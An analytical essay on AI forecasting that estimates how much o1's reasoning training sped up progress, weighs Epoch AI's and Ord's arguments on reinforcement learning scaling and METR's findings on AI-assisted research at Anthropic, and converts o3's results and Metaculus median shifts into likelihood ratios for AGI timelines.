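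Developers may already have been using reinforcement learning on code, or may have improved their data, before any of them trained a model to write long chains of thought. GPT-4 was also unusually far ahead of its rivals in 2023, which makes the year after it look slow. If ordinary models were really improving by 11 points a year by then, reasoning models improved only about a quarter faster, instead of more than twice as fast. That rate comes from just two models whose scores are uncertain by several points, so it is a reason to attribute only part of the speed-up to o1, but not a good estimate of how much.

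The trend in time horizons matches the timing of o1's release better. By Epoch AI's method, growth in time horizons sped up in October 2024, the month after o1-preview came out, but by only 40%.

### What the jump was worth

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated the jump in another way, by calculating how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's models against their training compute, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. The result was about 9 times on GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions. Other benchmarks and pairs of models gave results from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10.

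Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, which made it possible to estimate how much of this gain came from reasoning training and how much from thinking longer. If the model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Epoch AI thinks plausible but can't confirm, the two contributed about equally. Their effects multiply, so each was worth roughly a factor of three.

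A tenfold gain can be converted into time. Developers increase training compute about fourfold a year, and on Epoch AI's estimate better algorithms make each unit of it about three times as useful, so effective compute grows about 12-fold a year. At that rate a tenfold gain takes

log 10 ÷ log 12 ≈ 0.93 years,

or 11 months, which is close to the nine months that the ECI lines imply. The agreement is a little less impressive than it looks because both estimates depend on tests of mathematics and science, where reasoning helps most. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no gain from reasoning. Progress also looked slight on a test of creative writing and on one where the model guesses where a photograph was taken.

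### Why the speed-up might run out

The jump alone brought AGI about a year closer. o1 would have brought it much closer than that only if the faster rate of progress lasted, and there were good reasons to doubt that it would.

In May 2025 Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* pointed out that OpenAI had trained o3 four months after o1, with ten times as much reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek had used about 6 × 10²³ calculations for R1's reinforcement learning, while the largest training runs of any kind used more than 10²⁶, or roughly 170 times as many. Tenfold growth every three to five months would close that gap in 7 to 11 months. After that, reinforcement learning compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning might slow as well.

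Josh You, who wrote the essay, also thought developers might run short of suitable problems before they ran short of chips. But if better data and algorithms had caused most of the gains so far, progress could continue after compute growth slowed.

Ord made a more pessimistic argument in October 2025, using the two charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1. On one chart, each tenfold increase in test-time compute adds about 30 points of accuracy. On the other, accuracy rises from about 33% to 66% over two tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute, so each adds only about 16 points.

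A developer can therefore gain 30 points by letting the model think ten times as long, or by training it with about 100 times as much reinforcement learning. Going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times the thinking or 10,000 times the training. Ord checked the slope for reinforcement learning against a chart from the launch of o3, where accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in training, again about 16 points per tenfold increase.

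Poor returns didn't matter much while reinforcement learning was nearly free. Suppose that a model's pretraining takes 100 units of compute and its reinforcement learning takes 1. Each further row of this table buys the same 16 points:

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 1.09-fold |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8-fold |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5-fold |

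The first step raises the total cost by 9%, and the third multiplies it by more than five. Ord thought the leading companies were close to the expensive steps in the table. He expected them to rely increasingly on longer thinking, which customers pay for with every answer.

In Tremlett and Ord's discussion thread of February 2026, he expected progress to slow only a little in 2026 and noticeably from 2027 onwards. He added that METR's time horizons might keep rising partly because companies were spending more on each task, since the measure doesn't account for cost.

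### Epoch AI's answer to Ord

Epoch AI replied later that month. It accepted that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make use of longer answers, and that longer thinking is often the cheaper choice for problems a model can already solve that way. But it thought there was very little evidence for the factor of 10,000, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the axes, each chart has only a few points, and outsiders don't know the details that might affect the slopes.

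The slope also depends on the training method. Epoch AI cites a study in which one method of reinforcement learning had more than twice the slope of the one DeepSeek used for R1, though at a much smaller scale than o1. If OpenAI has improved its method by as much since 2024, a tenfold increase in training would now add about 32 points, slightly more than a tenfold increase in thinking would. OpenAI also had little reason to economize on reinforcement learning when it was such a small share of the cost. Epoch AI argued that the burden on customers is temporary because the price of any given ability falls so quickly.

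This answers Ord's point about the exchange rate well, but it only partly answers the table. Doubling the slope doubles the gain from each row, but the last row still requires 5.5 times as much training compute as the one before it. To keep up the pace of 2025, developers would have to keep finding better methods or better training problems, because they could no longer multiply reinforcement learning compute by ten every few months.

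### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

The ECI kept rising at about the same rate after the middle of 2025, which suggests the speed-up was not running out. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. That is a rise of 17 points in just under 13 months, or about 16 a year, compared with about 15 a year between o1-mini and GPT-5. If the index had returned to its rate from before the speed-up after GPT-5, the best score would have been about 157.

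Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, fitted to data from before Astra's release, predicts a score of 165.3 on the release date, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra scored slightly above the middle of that range. A few days earlier, in late August, the line was 2.5 points above the record of 162.5, which Claude Fable 5 had held since June. An observer could have taken those months for the start of the slowdown, but a single summer without a new record is weak evidence of one.

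So o1 almost certainly brought a faster rate of progress as well as a jump, at least on the kinds of task the ECI measures. The faster rate had lasted two years by September 2026, when the best reasoning models were about 20 points above the old trend line. The jump accounts for less than a quarter of that lead. Epoch AI warned that progress might slow once reinforcement learning had caught up with the rest of training, but it hasn't slowed so far. Ord's main forecast is about 2027 and later, so it remains untested.

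### How much of this was o1's method?

By 2026, companies had gone well beyond what OpenAI did with o1 by returning to larger pretraining runs and spending more on each answer. Four of the six models that set records on the ECI between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 were OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which use extra test-time compute. The Pro versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored 2 to 3 points more than the ordinary versions, equal to about two months of progress. From GPT-5 to the ordinary GPT-5.5, OpenAI's scores rose by 12 points a year, still about twice the old rate. Extra spending on each answer therefore explains part of the pace but probably not most of it, unless the ordinary versions also started using far more compute.

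The newest factor is that AI systems help to build their successors. Anthropic's models began to improve unusually quickly early in 2026, but Todd wrote at the time, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that it was too early to tell whether AI's help had already caused a further speed-up. METR then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, examining its internal data and interviewing about 15 employees.

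According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has gone from 1 unit a year to 2, 0.8 of the added unit comes from AI, and without that help the rate would be 1.2.

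These figures are much less certain than they sound. The estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also urged caution because the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

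Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. He also agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but thought it hard to say by how much.

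The ECI allows a rough check on released models. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and then 1.7 times as fast, by about 22 points a year, until Claude Fable 5. But Anthropic began the second period 3 points behind OpenAI and ended it in the lead, so some of the increase was catching up. This would explain why Anthropic's progress sped up while progress in the best model from any company hardly did, and why METR's estimate is lower when it includes other companies.

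It has again become hard to tell a jump from a faster rate of progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems), accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no change in rate. He thinks the unreleased models METR saw rule that out. But those models cover only a few months, and in December 2024 a few months of scores from o1-mini and o1 gave a slope that was much too steep.

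If METR is right, a forecaster should not use the pace of progress in late 2026 to estimate how much o1's method contributed in 2024. But the two can't be separated completely, because the systems that now help Anthropic's researchers are reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning on code among other things. Part of their help is therefore a delayed effect of the method OpenAI introduced with o1.

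## How far the results should move a forecast, and how far they did

A forecaster in December 2024 had three results to go on and did not know that faster progress would follow. OpenAI had found a second way to turn computing power into accuracy, o3-preview had scored at least 75% on ARC-AGI-1, and OpenAI said that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. The likelihood ratios estimated earlier for these results were about 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, each taking the earlier results as known. Multiplied together, they give 2.2, which raises a 25% probability of near AGI to 43%.

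Someone a little more impressed by each result might choose larger numbers:

1.5 × 1.6 × 1.25 = 3

The same 25% probability then rises to 50%. Both calculations are illustrations, because nobody can measure how often such a model would have appeared in 2024 if AGI were far off.

| Forecaster | Second use of compute | ARC-AGI-1 | FrontierMath | Product | Belief in near AGI, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
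| Earlier estimates | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 43% |
| More impressed | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 3.0 | 50% |
| More impressed, counting the scores as independent | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.84 | 56% |
| Sceptic | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.0 | 1.18 | 28% |

The forecaster who counts the scores as independent has made a mistake, because a second 1.6 counts the same good model twice.

The mistake adds only 6 points here, but it grows with each added benchmark. OpenAI also reported 88% on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, 71.7% on a set of real software repairs, and a rating on the programming site Codeforces that would put o3 175th among human competitors. If each of the five scores got a ratio of 1.6, the product would be 1.5 × 1.6⁵, or about 15.7, and a single model announcement would raise the belief from 25% to 84%.

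### Who should have changed their mind most

The sceptic's ratios are close to 1 because the sceptic thinks such results were coming anyway. A sceptic and an enthusiast can still agree about what to expect if AGI is near. Both might give the second use of compute a 90% chance in that case. If the enthusiast gives it a 60% chance when AGI is far off, the enthusiast's ratio is 1.5. If the sceptic gives it 85%, the sceptic's ratio is 1.06. The ratios differ because the two assign different probabilities to the result if AGI is far off, and that probability depends mostly on how much weight a person puts on the view that language models are a dead end.

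The earlier estimates show this when the far hypothesis is split into its two views:

| | AGI by 2031 | AGI in the late 2030s | Dead end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief before | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Probability of all three results | 12.8% | 9.1% | 2.3% |
| Belief after | 43% | 46% | 11% |

The dead-end view loses 26 points, of which 18 go to near AGI and 8 to the late 2030s. For someone who had never believed in a dead end, the three results together have a likelihood ratio of only 1.4, which raises a 25% belief in near AGI to 32%. For someone whose only alternative to near AGI was a dead end, the ratio is 5.7, which raises the same 25% to 65%. Their forecasts could move by these different amounts even if the two people agreed on every fact about o1 and o3 and every probability in the table's middle row.

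A commenter under *o3* made the same argument in terms of a wall that AI research might hit. The commenter said there has to be a wall somewhere if human work is to keep its value in the long run, and o3 had ruled out a few of the places where it might have been. Suppose the wall is equally likely to be in any of ten places, and o3 got past two of them. Its success then had an 80% chance if there is a wall and was certain if there isn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, in favor of there being no wall. For a ratio of 3, o3 would have had to get past two-thirds of the places.

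The commenters disagreed much more about what was still missing than about o3 itself. One listed things that mathematics and coding scores don't measure, such as designing a useful machine, running a business at a profit, noticing a con and learning from mistakes on the job. Another replied that o3 mostly lacked self-management and a memory for events, and that both would be fairly easy to add. A third thought the main obstacle was reliability, because few jobs can be left to a system that breaks down as soon as it makes an error, and so expected AGI to take longer.

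Some evidence also suggests that people who expect AGI soon predict higher scores, as a ratio above 1 requires. In the survey by Binksmith and colleagues, 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that those who expected human-level AI before 2030 gave higher forecasts for benchmarks such as FrontierMath than those who expected it later. This supports the direction of the update but not its size, because respondents were forecasting results for the end of 2025, not o3's results.

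### The median on Metaculus

Ryan Kidd reported in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* that the forecast date for AGI had moved a year earlier on Metaculus, to mid-2031, and from 2030 to 2029 on Manifold, where people bet with play money. Both moves were within the usual fluctuation. Kidd had no better estimate of his own and concluded that timelines were largely unchanged, though AGI might be a year closer.

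To compare the movement on Metaculus with the ratios above, the date has to become a probability. According to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, two days after the o3 announcement forecasters gave AGI, on the site's own definition, a 25% chance of arriving by July 2027, 50% by the start of 2032 and 75% by April 2043. That works out at about 5.6% a year before the median and 2.2% a year after it, so 4% a year is a reasonable figure close to the median. If the median moves from mid-2032 to mid-2031, the chance of AGI by the end of 2031 changes as follows:

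before: 50% − ½ × 4% = 48%

after: 50% + ½ × 4% = 52%

likelihood ratio: (52 ÷ 48) ÷ (48 ÷ 52) ≈ 1.17

Metaculus users had known about o1 since September, so they were reacting only to o3. Together, the earlier estimates for o3's two scores multiply the odds by about 1.6, which would have raised the crowd's forecast from 48% to 59%.

The next table applies the same rough conversion to later medians. The figures for February and March 2026 come from copies of the Metaculus page kept by Longterm Wiki, and the last comes from Metaculus's own list of AGI questions.

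| Date | Median for AGI | Chance by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Before o3 | July 2032 | 48% |
| 22 December 2024 | January 2032 | 50% |
| January 2025 | Mid-2031 | 52% |
| 22 February 2025 | April 2030 | 57% |
| 9 August 2025 | July 2032 | 48% |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | 45% |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | 47% |
| July 2026 | October 2032 | 47% |

Forecasters reacted faster on an easier Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which requires an AI to pass tests such as a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The median forecast was October 2027 some time before o3 was announced, December 2026 the day after, and October 2026 soon after that. By July 2026 it had moved to August 2028, later than it had been before the announcement.

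### Why the first move was so small

Kidd's suggestion that forecasters had partly expected the gains is plausible. The median forecast for AGI was 2032, and people who expected it that soon must also have expected a good deal of progress before then, including something like o1. The crowd's biggest shift came long before o3, when, according to The Decoder, the median moved about 25 years earlier, to 2031, within a single year.

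But forecasters can't have expected all of the results. Early forecasts of FrontierMath scores were too low, and the median forecast date for weakly general AI shifted earlier by about ten months. If o3 caused that shift, it surprised at least some forecasters.

Metaculus forecasters may also have been slow to react to o3. By 22 February 2025 their median had reached April 2030, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2031 had risen from 48% to 57%. That raised the odds by a factor of about 1.4, much closer to the 1.6 that the earlier estimates suggest. Only about 60 people had joined the question since December, so most of the change probably came from existing forecasters revising their numbers. However, DeepSeek had published R1 in the meantime, and OpenAI had announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Someone who brought their forecast forward by a year in February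 may have been reacting to either of these or belatedly to o3, and the median doesn't show which.

The upper quartile moved even further between December and February, from April 2043 to April 2038. Probability is spread so thinly over the distant future that a small change moves the date by years, so this shift need not mean that the dead-end view collapsed. Linear interpolation between the December quartiles gives a 64% chance of AGI by April 2038, which became 75% in February. That raises the odds by a factor of 1.7. The same method gives a factor of 1.5 for AGI by April 2030, but it is too crude for the difference to mean much.

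By August, the Metaculus median was back at July 2032. Forecasters may have decided that o3's scores were weak evidence after all, or the scores may have been good evidence and the following months brought equally good evidence in the other direction. The reasons people gave for changing their forecasts fit the second explanation better, as the Redwood Research post discussed below shows.

So the small move that Kidd found is not good evidence that o3 deserved a small update. He measured it within weeks of the announcement, while the crowd's forecast was still moving, and the forecasters had already expected a lot. The ratio of 1.4 reached in February better reflects how informed people took that winter's news as a whole.

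### What surveys can add

Surveys of AI researchers are usually too coarse to detect a change of a year or two. In the 2023 round of a large survey run by the research group AI Impacts, respondents gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that this was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 round. When the question was instead about all occupations becoming fully automatable, the 50% date was 2116. Machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every job, so the wording alone seems to have moved the answer by 69 years.

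AI Impacts' *FAQ* confirms another round of the survey in 2024. Researchers answered it around December, and it is unclear how many did so before o3 was announced on the 20th. If some answered before the announcement and others after, comparing this round with the 2023 one would mix people who had heard of o3 with people who hadn't. Separating the answers by day would give a much better measure of o3's effect.

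### People who changed their forecasts, and people who didn't

The 96 experts behind the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) finished writing on 5 December, before OpenAI announced o3, so the report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, added a note about it. He wrote that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought a result like o3's on ARC-AGI was out of reach. He took it as evidence that the pace of progress might stay high or increase, and thought extra test-time compute might overcome some earlier limits. But he pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knew what o3 could do in real work, particularly on open-ended tasks.

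Bengio gave no date for AGI in the note. His surprise means he had thought the score unlikely, but it would justify a large change in his forecast only if he would have thought the score much more likely had he assumed AGI was near. Garrison Lovely had a clearer reason to update. He had argued that progress was slowing, and he revised that view in *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* because o3 was direct evidence against it.

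Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went further in his newsletter, Import AI (2024), three days after the announcement. He predicted that AI would progress faster in 2025 than in 2024, and thought "basically no one is pricing in just how drastic the progress will be". He expected faster progress because companies could combine the new training with better pretrained models. He also quoted Jason Wei of OpenAI, who pointed out that o3 had followed o1 after only three months, whereas a new pretrained model took one to two years.

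On that last point, Clark was mostly wrong about people in the field. When Epoch AI checked the forecasts from Binksmith and colleagues' survey, the median was about right for most of the benchmarks related to AI research. But half of these respondents expected human-level AI by 2030, so they were hardly typical of the public, and Clark may have been right about the public.

Ord thought o3's results should change views of AI progress very little. Writing for Forethought, he called the public data "only weak evidence", because nobody had tested o1 and o3 at the same cost and OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC puzzles. His objection makes the ARC-AGI score weaker evidence. It applies less to the first result, that a second use of compute existed, because that result rests on o1 and DeepSeek reproduced it the month after o3 was announced.

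Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, was more impressed by the models' reinforcement learning than by their extra thinking time. He argued in early 2025 that longer thinking mainly brings forward abilities that would have come a year or two later, while reinforcement learning can produce abilities that pretraining on internet text can't. A shift of one to two years would raise the Metaculus crowd's forecast from 48% to between 52% and 56%, which multiplies the odds by 1.2 to 1.4. That is an upper limit on how far thinking time alone should move a forecast of affordable AGI, because Todd's shift applies to what people can get by paying more for an answer.

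Chollet, whose ARC-AGI-1 benchmark had caused much of the excitement, wrote in January 2025 that people didn't appreciate how simple it was. He had designed it as a very basic test of the ability to deal with something new. A model that fails such a test clearly lacks that ability, but one that passes may have only a little of it. This is a reason for o3's success to move a forecast less than its failure would have moved it in the other direction.

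The most confident statements came from people running AI companies. In November 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he could see the company's progress continuing to compound for years. By January he was saying that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as traditionally understood. Gwern Branwen, in his comment under Kidd's post, thought OpenAI's staff had become almost euphoric because they had watched scores rise from GPT-4o to o3 and expected them to keep rising. He added that he did not believe OpenAI had built AGI or was about to.

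Altman had seen results that outsiders hadn't, but his confidence is still only weak evidence that AGI is near, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1. OpenAI needs enormous sums for data centres, so it has reason to sound confident whether AGI is five years away or twenty. Another commenter also doubted that the euphoric accounts belonged to OpenAI staff. The employees he could identify were mostly silent or playing down the excitement.

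### The swings of 2025 and 2026

According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, the belief that AGI would arrive soon spread through the AI world after o1 and o3, then reversed in the second half of 2025. 80,000 Hours says that by the end of the year, many forecasts were later than they had been before reasoning models existed.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains why one forecaster moved his AGI forecast to later dates. He had thought it quite plausible that 2025 would bring unusually fast progress, and it didn't, even though he counted o3 as a 2025 model because it went on sale that April. He came to think that AI could fully automate AI research before 2028 only with a fairly large breakthrough, and that steady fast progress with known methods would probably not be enough.

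This forecaster had considered a future in which o3 was the start of much faster progress, and the next eight months made that future less likely. He did not decide that o3's scores had been meaningless. Someone who raises a forecast because of a new method should expect to lower it if the method's next results are ordinary, and raising it may still have been correct.

Opinion then shifted again. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. Wiblin recorded a video on why experts' timelines had lengthened, but they were shortening again by the time he published it. The Metaculus forecast moved much less than these accounts suggest, from April 2033 in February 2026 to September 2032 in March and October 2032 in July.

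The July median is slightly later than the one before o3, but a forecast should slip as time passes without AGI. In December 2024 the crowd gave AGI a 25% chance by July 2027, which suggests perhaps 12% by July 2026. Once AGI had failed to arrive by then, the 50% chance of its arriving by the end of 2031 should have become

(50 − 12) ÷ (100 − 12) ≈ 43%.

The crowd's forecast was about 47%, so everything else it had learned in those 19 months had raised the odds of near AGI by a factor of about 1.2. That factor depends on the guess that the crowd had given AGI a 12% chance of arriving by July 2026. If the crowd had given it only 6%, the passing of time alone would have produced the 47% forecast.
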